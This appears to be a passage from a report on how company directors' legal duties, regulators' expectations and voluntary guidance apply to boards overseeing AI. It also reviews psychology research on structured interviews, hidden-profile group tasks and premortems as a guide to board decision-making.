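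| Protection for business decisions | A presumption in directors' favour | A statutory defence for rational, disinterested and suitably informed decisions made in good faith | No statutory rule, but judges rarely second-guess commercial decisions |
| Can the company waive damages in advance? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can sue? | The company, or shareholders in a derivative suit | The company, shareholders with a court's permission, or the regulator | The company or its liquidator, or shareholders with a court's permission |

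The biggest practical difference is that Australia's regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can ask a court to fine directors for carelessness and ban them from managing companies. It does not need a shareholder willing to pay for a lawsuit. In the UK, the government can seek to disqualify unfit directors, but no regulator can seek fines simply because a director breached section 174. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused could not rely on the directors' duty of care to sue them in any of the three places, because directors owe that duty to the company.

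The UK test also depends on what each director knows. A retired retailer on the insurer's board must show the skill expected of anyone in the role, while a machine-learning specialist must also use their extra knowledge. This may discourage some specialists from joining boards, but it also makes it harder for them to stay silent about a fault they recognise. A Mondaq article on English law warns that directors who do not question or verify an AI system's analysis could face a claim under section 174 if the analysis is wrong and the company loses money.

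A heavy workload is a poor excuse for not reading board papers carefully. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and outside auditors. The judge found that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. He rejected their argument that they had been given too much information, because a board can control what it receives. Directors who turn to AI summaries because they have 600 pages to read could expect a court to reject that argument too.

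How much directors must understand about AI is still unsettled. In his 2026 lecture *Directors' Duties in the AI Era*, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, asks whether a director with only rudimentary knowledge of the company's AI would breach section 180, and whether directors might even have a duty to use AI themselves. He mostly declines to answer, because the questions may come before him in court.

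### Relying on reports written with AI

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from staff or experts. According to Uebler (2020), this protection goes back more than sixty years. For outside experts, it applies only if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Langenbucher (2024) writes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that courts review these two conditions strictly, without applying the business judgment rule.

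Directors can lose the protection if they ask too little. Trans Union's directors said they had relied on Van Gorkom's 20-minute presentation, but the court said a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". The presentation did not count as a report because Van Gorkom had not studied the company's value himself. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed several ways for shareholders to defeat a claim of reliance on an expert, such as showing that the directors never relied on the advice or that they missed something so obvious that no advice could excuse them.

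An AI system is not an officer, an employee or any other person the statute covers. Another Mondaq article, on Delaware law, concludes that a board must therefore rely on the people who use the AI and validate its output. *Can Boards Rely on AI-Assisted Management Reports?* (Peregrine and Sorensen, 2026) traces the right of reliance to the board's power to delegate daily operations to management. It seems to follow that a report written with AI can still be management's report, as long as a manager competent to check it presents it as their own work. If a manager merely forwards what a model wrote, nobody with delegated responsibility has vouched for it.

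Suppose the insurer's head of claims gives the board a quarterly report that puts wrongful refusals at 1%. She explains that a model drafted the text and that her staff calculated the figure by re-examining 500 files. The directors can reasonably rely on the figure unless they know of something that contradicts it, such as a jump in successful appeals. If the model also produced the figure and she cannot say how, they should ask for the calculation before relying on the figure.

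Directors can ask this only if they know that management used AI. The law firm Simpson Grierson reports a suggestion by Bell that boards require management to disclose whether it used AI in a board report, how it used it, what it verified and whether it considers the information reliable. The disclosure would take a few lines at the top of each report. But managers could paste in a stock sentence without checking anything, so directors would sometimes have to ask to see the checks.

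Other countries also require directors to assess the information and advice they receive. Australian law presumes that it was reasonable to rely on certain people, such as employees and professional advisers, but the director must also have assessed the information independently, as the law firm Holding Redlich explains. Bell leaves open whether relying on AI could qualify. Germany's highest civil court requires directors to check that an expert's opinion is plausible. In the case behind this rule, described by Langenbucher, executives raised capital by an illegal method that a lawyer on their own supervisory board had suggested. The court did not accept that relying on him was enough.

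Directors who use AI on their own have less protection. If a director has a chatbot summarise the board pack, section 141(e) probably does not protect them when they rely on its mistakes, because no officer presented the summary to the board. The American law firm Goodwin (2026) advises boards to treat such tools as part of their own reporting system, with approved products and periodic reviews. According to Mark Neely's *AI in the boardroom* (2026), Australia's Federal Court accepted in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) that directors use AI to get through their papers, but objected to them relying privately on summaries without an agreed policy.

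Neely also describes a smaller Australian case, *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, in which two directors asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution. The judge found that the two directors had treated the third, who was also a shareholder, oppressively. Neely acknowledges that neither case holds that a director is liable simply for using a summary tool.

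### Whether AI changes the standard

Scholars disagree about whether these rules can stay as they are. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) argues that AI does not alter the *Caremark* standard, only how people prove good or bad faith. It focuses mainly on companies that use AI for supervision itself, for example to look for money laundering or filter employees' complaints. Directors of such companies need not understand how the model works, but they must make a good-faith effort to have it tested and supervised. Matera's companion article, *Algorithmic Oversight*, suggests putting a named manager in charge of the system, reviewing its performance periodically, and making sure that staff can report problems with it to the board.

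If the model misses a fraud, the directors cannot have consciously ignored a warning it never gave. But Matera identifies a new kind of red flag, which is evidence that the monitoring system is failing. Suppose a bank's software reports fewer suspicious payments every quarter while regulators and whistleblowers report more. A director who sees both trends and does nothing may be acting in bad faith, even if the software flagged none of the crimes.

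Matera is convincing about the standard, because bad faith is a state of mind, and AI doesn't change what it means to know about a problem and ignore it. His new red flag also follows from *Stone*, although he uses that case as an example of directors failing to respond to repeated violations, and AmSouth's directors won. But the standard gives boards little incentive to look for their software's mistakes. A board that never asks how many frauds its software misses will have few signs of failure to ignore. It is then liable only if it utterly failed to set up a reporting system, and a shallow system may be enough to avoid that. Shapira and colleagues worry that warnings attract lawsuits, and a board that measures its software's mistakes similarly gives shareholders more to sue over.

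Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, are less sure that courts can keep deferring to directors. They argue that judges defer because they assume directors largely make their decisions themselves, which becomes doubtful when an opaque system shapes a decision and the directors cannot meaningfully question it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to oversee, document and trace their use of certain AI systems, though it does not regulate boards. Montagnani and Passador think these requirements make it harder for directors to claim that they exercised judgment when they merely accepted an output.

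They also warn that companies may produce the documents the Act requires without anyone thinking about the risks, which they compare to what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification". A judge might then take the documents as proof that the board had exercised judgment. They propose no new duties and would keep the business judgment rule where AI informs human judgment, but they would withhold it where AI replaces that judgment, because there the rule would protect "not discretion, but abdication".

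Matera describes what Delaware courts require of directors who supervise, while Montagnani and Passador ask whether judges have good reason to defer to directors who decide, so they disagree less than it first appears and could both be right. An insurer's directors might be safe in court after approving whatever takeover price a model recommended, even though they had exercised very little of the judgment that the court was protecting. Long before AI, boards also relied on calculations by actuaries and bankers that they could not follow, and courts still deferred to those boards. Anyone who argues that AI is different has to explain why directors can question a banker more usefully than a model.

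Langenbucher argues that a director can ask an expert why something is true and judge the answer against her own experience, but a predictive model finds correlations without a theory behind them. If a board asks a model how the market will receive its share offering, the model might rely on the company's credit rating, or on the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange. The directors may not find out which, and they cannot tell from a list of the variables whether the pattern will last. This part of her argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because current language models can discuss a recommendation at length and answer objections. But their explanations may not match how they produced the recommendation, so directors may still not learn what it was based on.

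*Ownership and Trust* (2025) argues that boards need not avoid opaque systems. It proposes low, medium or enhanced scrutiny, depending on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of its core the board hands to the AI. If a model suggests a promising antibiotic, the board can treat the chance of error as an ordinary business risk and invest without knowing why the model chose it. If a model picks a new director and the board goes along despite its doubts, it is less clear that the decision is the board's own. Under this proposal, courts should give directors the least room where the law leaves little to business judgment, as with discrimination. The insurer's board would face little scrutiny when AI suggests a new market and a great deal when AI decides which customers' claims to refuse.

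This is more useful to a board than a general instruction to keep humans involved, because it shows directors where to spend their limited time. But it is a proposal, and Delaware judges do not grade their scrutiny this way. The scale also measures how the board uses AI, not how much damage the decision could do. Under this scheme, directors who decided to release a dangerous model without using AI to make the decision would be making a pure business judgment and would face very little scrutiny.

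*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from a different duty, the duty to act in the company's best interests. It compares several common-law countries and finds that directors deciding whether to adopt AI are "pretty watertight" against challenges under that duty. Lawsuits are extremely rare, and in some countries the main test is whether the director honestly believed the decision would help the company. Employees who lose their jobs to AI have almost no way to enforce the duty.

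The exceptions mostly involve dishonesty or a complete failure to consider the company's interests. One example is a technology committee chair who knows an audit found faults in an AI system but does not tell the board before it votes to expand the system's use. Another is a board that knowingly exaggerates the company's use of AI to investors. According to the paper, claims that directors merely failed to learn about AI belong under the separate duty of care, where Australian and British directors are more exposed to liability. The paper covers only companies that adopt AI, so it offers little reassurance to directors of companies that develop it.

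### Making the company pay

Strine, who later became Delaware's Chief Justice, thinks society should rely first on rules from outside the company. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) compares AI with tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline and opioids, which companies sold at a profit while others bore much of the harm. Strine rejects a premise of Fama and Jensen's theory of the board, that shareholders receive only what is left after everyone else has been paid. He argues that companies pay out profits for years before the harm becomes clear, and that shareholders do not have to give the money back.

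He therefore leans towards strict liability at first for companies whose AI harms other people. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the company could not defend itself by saying it did not understand its own system. Once reliable ways of proving safety exist, the law might allow a defence for companies that can show their AI was safer than human decision-making alone. To stop companies from hiding risky AI in a subsidiary with no money, he would make liability pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches a business that can pay.

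The company would bear this liability, not its directors personally, but it would change what they have to consider. If the frontier developer had to pay for the hospital attacks, even directors who cared only about shareholders would have a reason to delay the release. Shareholders would also have a loss to sue over. Petrin (2026) similarly describes how harm to outsiders can lead to lawsuits against the company and then against its directors, although he thinks existing liability rules can broadly be adapted to AI.

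Strict liability works less well for the worst disasters. A developer worth $100 billion cannot pay for $2 trillion of damage, so once the damage exceeds the company's worth, its shareholders have nothing more to lose. Strine would make individual investors pay if the company at the top of the corporate chain had too little money, but that would overturn the limited liability on which most investment depends, and it would be hard to enforce against millions of shareholders. For harm on that scale, his argument for rules that apply before a company releases anything is stronger. Such rules would also strengthen the oversight duty, because directors who knowingly ignored them would be breaking the law rather than just taking a risk.

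## What regulators, codes and professional bodies ask of boards

Few AI laws place duties directly on directors. Most place them on the company, and the board is involved because it supervises the executives who carry them out. Financial regulators go further and tell boards what they expect, in guidance that is not law but that a bank or insurer would be unwise to ignore. Standards bodies and directors' associations give the most detailed advice, which is voluntary.

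### Laws on AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply or use AI systems. The heaviest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A company that uses such a system must monitor its performance, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. Montagnani and Passador argue that this exposes directors indirectly, because they authorise and supervise systems that are lawful only if the company meets these duties. They see more direct exposure where the company uses AI to choose its own executives or directors.

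The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. Montagnani and Passador object that software that filters CVs by keyword may carry much the same obligations as a fully autonomous hiring platform. Sorting this way can also leave out systems that matter. For insurers, the high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so software that refuses water-damage claims would probably fall outside it. A board that looked only at systems covered by the Act would overlook this software. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

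Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) sets out. Those with the most advanced models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks (harms that could affect society as a whole), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

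Unlike the Act, the Code deals with boards. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must write a safety framework that describes, among other things, who is responsible for systemic risk. Oversight belongs with the "management body in its supervisory function", the EU's term for a board in its supervising role, or with another suitable independent body. The Commission presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if it does four things:

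- It gives oversight to a specific board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or to an independent body.
- It makes the executives who run the risky activities responsible for managing the risks.
- It has a different executive, who does not run those activities, support and monitor that work.
- It gives someone, such as the head of internal audit, the job of checking that the arrangements work and reporting to the overseers.

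This arrangement is close to the three lines model, with a board committee above the three lines. It assigns oversight of the risk but does not specify who decides whether to accept it. The developer must set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them before it puts a model on the EU market, but the Code does not reserve either task for directors. A board committee could therefore oversee the process correctly without voting on a release.

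California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. California therefore now has the law that would have changed the outcome for the directors who released the dangerous model. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries it out, but the developer chooses those practices and need not involve the board. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

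SB 53 does mention directors in its whistleblower provisions. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Directors therefore have a right to information about AI that did not start with management. They will also find it harder to claim they did not know about a problem, because a report that reaches them may be a red flag under the oversight duty.

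### Financial regulators

In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension trustees, examined how a group of large institutions used AI. In its letter to the industry, APRA (2026) reported that directors were keen on the benefits, but many lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about the risks. It said they also relied too much on suppliers' presentations and did not look closely enough at problems such as unpredictable AI behaviour.

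APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to know enough about AI to set direction and challenge management. They should also oversee an AI strategy that fits the company's appetite for risk, with monitoring that covers suppliers and "clearly defined triggers" for acting when a system goes wrong. The rest of the letter concerns executives, who should keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, name an owner for each stage of a system's life and involve people in high-risk decisions. APRA also found that firms were checking AI by sampling its output at intervals, which suits systems that stay the same but can miss a model that gets worse between checks.

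When APRA published the letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but the law firm Clayton Utz concludes in *APRA's AI letter* (2026) that the letter's expectations go materially beyond the wording of the existing standards. Both descriptions seem accurate. The letter creates no new legal duty, but APRA threatens enforcement against firms that manage AI risks inadequately, and its staff will presumably use the letter to decide which firms those are.

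Some existing standards already bind boards. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's note, highlights the standards on operational risk and information security. The operational risk standard, CPS 230, normally treats claims processing as critical for an insurer and requires the board to approve limits on how much disruption the insurer will tolerate. An Australian insurer's directors must therefore make a formal decision about the service their claims software provides. But the limits concern interruptions, so software that wrongly refused valid claims without breaking down would stay within them.

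In May 2026 ASIC, the regulator that can sue careless directors, sent the industry its own letter on cyber risk from frontier AI. It required firms to put the letter before the full board and the committee that oversees risk. This requirement is useful to a regulator because a firm can prove that it complied, but the minutes may show only that the directors "noted" the letter. The letter could easily become one of the defensive agenda items that Shapira and colleagues describe.

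The two regulators' joint paper, published in August 2026 after meetings with more than 380 firms, is more demanding. Boards should decide in advance who can shut a system down, who can escalate a problem, which services to restore first and how to communicate. The regulators regard it as a priority gap if directors would be discussing such questions "for the first time during an incident". They are asking directors to exercise judgment before they are under pressure, which is the main reason for fixing a procedure in advance. Corrs Chambers Westgarth advises firms to rehearse these decisions and have the board approve the results.

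The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, but they do not apply yet. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the board and senior management should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, and set the firm's risk appetite, policies and procedures. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, shows the expectations on oversight and risk management starting on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over each system's life cycle a year later. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the regulator can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses how risky the firm is.

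Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, OSFI, issued *Guideline E-23* (2025) on managing risk from models, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, senior management sets up the reporting to the board, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements*. The board therefore still depends on management for information, as it usually does.

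### Voluntary standards and guides

The G20/OECD Principles treat AI as one risk among many. Under them, boards should decide how much risk the company will accept and regularly evaluate their own performance and skills. This lets directors decide how much time AI deserves but gives them no guidance on how to judge that.

ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) is an international standard for companies' governing bodies. Its central point is that the governing body remains accountable for what the company does with AI, including decisions it lets a system make. Directors should therefore review whether the company's policies, controls and delegations still suit decisions that people no longer make. For example, an insurer that lets a junior handler refuse claims up to £1,000 should ask what limit applies to software that does the same job 10,000 times faster. The standard only gives guidance, so a company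 cannot be certified as following it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. "Govern", one of its four functions, lists 19 desired outcomes, including an inventory of AI systems, clear roles, staff training, plans for retiring systems safely, and periodic reviews whose frequency the company chooses. Another is that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST includes boards among those with oversight tasks, but none of the 19 outcomes is specifically about directors. A board can use the list to question management, but it will have to work out its own role.

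Directors' associations fill that gap. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2024), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute, has eight elements, ranging from roles, skills and policies to consulting the people whom AI affects and monitoring results. The consultation element is unusual because most of the other guidance treats harm to outsiders as a legal or reputational risk to the company. An insurer that consulted its customers might learn, for example, that people whose claims its software had refused did not know they could appeal.

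The American guide, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), is more specific about what a board should do. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, divide the work into four pillars: strategy, capital allocation, risk and technology competency. Under these headings, they recommend that boards:

- discuss why AI matters to the company, and put it on the agenda of the annual strategy retreat;
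- review AI spending in the annual budget;
- ask management for a map of AI tools, the data they can reach and the controls on them;
- hear from internal and external risk experts, and have the full board review a company-wide risk report, for example once a year;
- write AI duties into committee charters and check directors' claims to expertise.

Sandlin and colleagues doubt that quarterly updates are enough, and suggest that some boards may need reports monthly or even every two weeks. They also warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. More frequent reports do not prevent this if management writes all of them. Outside experts help more, provided the board chooses them.

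The guide encourages boards to adopt AI as well as control it. It recommends protecting promising experiments from early budget cuts, and counts it as a warning sign if data governance is seen only as a compliance cost. This is reasonable because a board's job includes making money. But the guide also suggests measuring the share of pilot projects that go into full use, and gives 15% to 25% as a realistic range. A chief executive who knows that directors are watching that figure has a reason to push through a weak pilot. Staff of the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium led by chief executives, helped to write the guide. That gives its advice a management point of view, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

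### Telling investors

On 4 December 2025, the Investor Advisory Committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, recommended that listed companies disclose how they define AI, how, if at all, the board oversees its use, and what material effects it has on their operations and customers. The recommendation concerns disclosure, so a company could comply by reporting that its board had no arrangements for overseeing AI.

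The SEC must respond to the advisory committee's recommendations but need not adopt them. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, preferred to rely on existing principles-based disclosure rules, which apply to whatever is material, rather than write a new rule for each technology. Those rules already cover the board's role in overseeing risk generally. In 2023, however, the SEC adopted a specific requirement for companies to describe their boards' oversight of cybersecurity risk.

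Each approach has advantages. A specific rule would make companies easier to compare and might embarrass boards with nothing to report into acting. But it would also encourage companies to use standard paragraphs drafted by lawyers, and Shapira and colleagues would expect it to displace some other subject from the board's agenda.

### What the requirements have in common

| | Who should follow it | What the board decides | What the board receives | How often | Who checks |
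|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | No set interval for boards | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Nothing specific, but a board committee or independent body oversees systemic risk | Assurance that risk controls work | Developer reassesses its framework at least yearly | The Commission's AI Office |
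| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing specific | Employees' reports of danger, and the company's responses | At least quarterly | California's attorney general |
| APRA's standards and letter | Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees | Limits on disruption (binding); oversight of AI strategy and triggers (expected) | Monitoring reports that cover suppliers | No set interval for AI | APRA, through supervision and enforcement |
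| Singapore's guidelines | Financial institutions, from October 2027 | Risk appetite and policies, with senior management | Reporting on AI risk | Depends on the firm's use of AI | The Monetary Authority of Singapore |
| G20/OECD Principles | Voluntary | How much risk to accept | Accurate, relevant and timely information | Regular self-evaluation | Nobody, unless a government adopts them |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | Voluntary | Policies, and what to delegate to AI | Reports on how the company uses AI | No set interval | Nobody |
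| NIST's "Govern" function | Voluntary | Nothing specific to boards | Nothing specific to boards | The company chooses | The company |
| NACD's guide, by Sandlin and colleagues | Voluntary | Strategy, AI budget and committee duties | A map of AI tools, and expert briefings | Up to every two weeks | The board |
| Australian directors' guide | Voluntary | Roles, policies and accountability | Reports on risks and results | Regularly | The board |
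| SEC committee's proposal | Listed US companies, if adopted | Nothing | Nothing | With company filings | The SEC and investors |

Laws such as the AI Act carry the strongest penalties but give directors the least guidance on what to do. Voluntary guides such as NACD's are more practical, but a company can't be fined for ignoring them. The financial regulators come closest to combining practical guidance with penalties.

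Despite these differences, five items recur: an inventory of AI uses, a named owner for each system, limits on risk, a line of reporting to the board, and training for directors. They depend on one another. The insurer's board cannot set a limit for claims software missing from the inventory, and a limit achieves little if no named person has to report breaches. Without training, directors may accept a limit that is far too loose.

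The guidance on training differs most from the older idea that directors can leave technical matters to experts. APRA expects boards to have enough AI literacy for "effective challenge", and Sandlin and colleagues want every director to have a basic knowledge of AI, so that the board does not depend on one specialist or committee. They describe a training exercise in which directors handled a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system. The exercise revealed gaps in the company's procedures, and it probably teaches directors more than a lecture on how models work.

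Agreement on these five items does not show that they prevent harm. NACD's guide gives examples of practices that made directors more engaged, but the examples have no comparison group, and engaged directors may still make bad decisions. A survey of directors in the same guide suggests that many boards have not adopted the items.

### Guidance on reaching a decision

Even with the inventory, owner, limits, reports and training in place, directors still have to make decisions, and the guidance on how to make them is uneven. Of the six parts of structured judgment, it is strongest on criteria and triggers. The EU Code requires developers to define and justify levels of risk in advance and to specify the protections each level needs. It also requires tests at set points, for example after a certain amount of model training. APRA wants triggers that prompt action when a system misbehaves. Sandlin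 and colleagues treat running several pilots "without predetermined success thresholds" as a warning sign, and they look for explicit decisions to continue or stop.

Most of these are tasks that management does and the board reviews. Discussion among the directors gets much less attention. APRA asks for effective challenge without explaining how a board might organise it. NACD's guide supplies broad questions to start a discussion, such as why AI is strategically relevant, with the aim of reaching a shared understanding. That aim suits a first conversation but not a decision about whether software may refuse claims, because a director with doubts may feel that the board has already agreed. NIST comes closer by recommending that a team with varied backgrounds and expertise inform decisions about AI risk, although its recommendation is for the whole organisation.

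None of these documents requires or recommends that directors write down their separate views before they talk. They also contain little on recording the board's reasons. The EU Code requires extensive written justification from the developer, but a committee could receive all of it and record only that it had done so. Directors have to turn to general advice such as the FRC's, which is not about AI, for guidance on organising challenge and recording objections.

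Regulators may leave this gap because they think they can judge an inventory or a risk limit but should not tell directors how to run their discussions. Delaware judges defer to boards for a similar reason. Boards also differ too much for one procedure to suit them all. These are reasonable arguments against making a procedure compulsory, but they do not explain why voluntary guides give directors so much help with committee charters and so little with reaching decisions.

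### The charge that they produce checklists

Critics complain that guidance like this gives boards boxes to tick. Montagnani and Passador make this complaint about the AI Act's paperwork, which they say can also make a complicated system look orderly and so hide the risks the paperwork is supposed to reveal. In their view, ethics boards, outside audits and training count in directors' favour only as evidence that real oversight took place.

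NIST anticipated this objection and wrote in its framework that the suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist". Sandlin and colleagues do not answer it directly, but they write that practices will differ from company to company and that their framework leaves boards flexibility. Singapore's regulator describes its approach as based on principles and proportionate to risk, which firms strongly supported in its consultation. All three replies address the complaint that one list cannot suit every company. They are weaker against the complaint that a company can complete a list, even a tailored one, without thinking.

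For example, the insurer's inventory includes the claims software, which the head of claims owns. The board has set a limit of 2% for wrongful refusals and receives a quarterly report that gives the rate as 1%. Every director has attended a training day. All five items are in place, but none of them requires anyone to ask how the 1% was calculated. The head of claims bases it on customers who appealed, and most customers who are wrongly refused never appeal.

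Checklists are still useful for catching omissions, and APRA found many, including weak monitoring after launch and contracts without audit rights. Few firms had tested how they would replace an important AI supplier. A board with no AI inventory would benefit a good deal from making one, even mechanically. The criticism of checklists applies most strongly to companies that already have the basics and treat them as proof of good oversight.

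Much therefore depends on who checks and what they look at. The EU's AI Office will see a developer's framework and its reports on each model, but both are the company's own account of its process. No outsider checks whether a company has followed NACD's guide. APRA's supervisors can go further by interviewing directors and comparing their answers with the board papers. They could ask the insurer's directors how the head of claims arrived at 1%, or ask to see an AI proposal that the board had changed or refused, along with the board's reasons.

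## Experiments on structured and unstructured judgment

Most guidance on AI covers what boards should oversee but includes little on how to reach a decision. Psychologists have tested several ways of reaching one, though mostly on students, job interviewers and small groups solving invented problems. Of the parts of structured judgment, scoring a choice against criteria fixed beforehand has the most evidence behind it. Organised challenge has less, and experimenters have hardly studied triggers for review.

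### Job interviews

The largest body of evidence comes from hiring, where researchers can compare judgments about people with how well they do the job. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain the results of a re-analysis they published in 2022. Scores from structured interviews had an average correlation of .42 with job performance, compared with .19 for unstructured interviews, where 0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction. The estimates draw on roughly 100 studies of structured interviews, covering about 7,900 people, and about 30 studies of unstructured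 ones, covering about 3,100. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two candidates is the better worker about 64% of the time with structured interviews and 56% with unstructured ones, compared with 50% by chance.

Both figures are lower than earlier estimates. A much-cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter gave .51 and .38, and Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) cite an earlier review that gave .44 and .33. People a company has already hired tend to differ less than its applicants, which makes interviews look less accurate than they are. Researchers therefore adjust the correlations upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had made large adjustments to many studies that hardly needed any. Correcting this and adding newer data lowered both estimates but widened the gap between them.

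Results vary widely around these averages. By Sackett and colleagues' estimates, the correlation for structured interviews falls below .18 in about one setting in ten, while the best unstructured interviews do almost as well as a typical structured one. In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy, who are interview researchers, welcome the high ranking but want the field to look beyond the average. A scoresheet alone clearly isn't enough, and the methods that predict best tend to be the ones designed for a particular job. If the same is true of boards, an insurer's directors would learn more by scoring claims software on its rate of wrongful refusals than by giving it a general mark for "responsible AI".

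The evidence from interviews applies to boards only by analogy, because interviewers judge many candidates for similar jobs, whereas a board may decide only once whether to release a particular model. The comparison between structured and unstructured interviews is also mostly across different studies, so some of the gap could come from differences between the employers that use each kind. Even so, it is the closest thing to a large test of structured judgment against real results.

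### What groups fail to pool

A board should know more than any one director if its directors share what they know. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Each member of a group receives some shared facts that favour a wrong answer and a fact that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining the separate facts, and nobody knows in advance who has what.

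*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses a task in which four people choose between three places to go in an emergency. They all know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One person also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The group needs to combine these facts to rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

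Across three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start chose correctly 60.4% of the time, so discussion closed only a little over half the gap.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of those only one person knew. The difference was about two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

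An insurer's board could easily have a hidden profile. One director, a former actuary, knows that customers who are wrongly refused rarely appeal. Another has heard that the software supplier is losing engineers. A third sits on the board of a company that had trouble with the same product. Each director might think their fact too minor to raise, while all of them see the same reassuring error rate in the board pack.

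But sharing all the facts may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read a discussion containing all the facts instead of taking part in one. People still hardly ever chose the right candidate when their initial information had pointed to the wrong one, because they tended to judge new facts by whether they fitted the view they already held.

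Structured judgment asks directors to write down a view before the meeting, and a director who has committed to approving the software may then defend that view against better evidence. Hearing other people's views too early can also do harm. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010) that people who learned what others preferred paid less attention to the facts those others offered.

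The chair can reduce both problems by asking directors to send in facts, doubts and estimates before the meeting, and to give verdicts only after the group has gone through them. This uses separate assessments more narrowly than asking everyone to vote in advance, and the evidence supports it better.

Writing things down can also bring out doubts that directors would otherwise keep to themselves. IoD NZ's *The AI director that never cast a vote* describes a review of one real board's past decisions. On contested items, one director in three had written down doubts but had not voiced them. Agreement came quickly, especially when the most senior person spoke first. This is a single case, and the figures come from Hutcheson's account of the briefing at which the board heard them. But the pattern is what one would expect from the laboratory studies, and a chair could deal with much of it by collecting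 the written doubts and speaking last.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed, and each person writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method, often citing a statistic about its benefits. In *The premortem*, Collins quotes the usual version, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

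The source of that claim is *Back to the Future* (1989), by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but the paper does not support it. Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain imagined events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain to happen. They counted and classified the explanations but did not test whether they were correct, so the 30% describes, at most, how many more reasons people gave. The effect came mainly from treating the event as certain, whether people imagined it in the past or the future. The useful part of a premortem is therefore probably the instruction to assume that the plan failed, because people who are asked "what might go wrong?" can answer that nothing much will.

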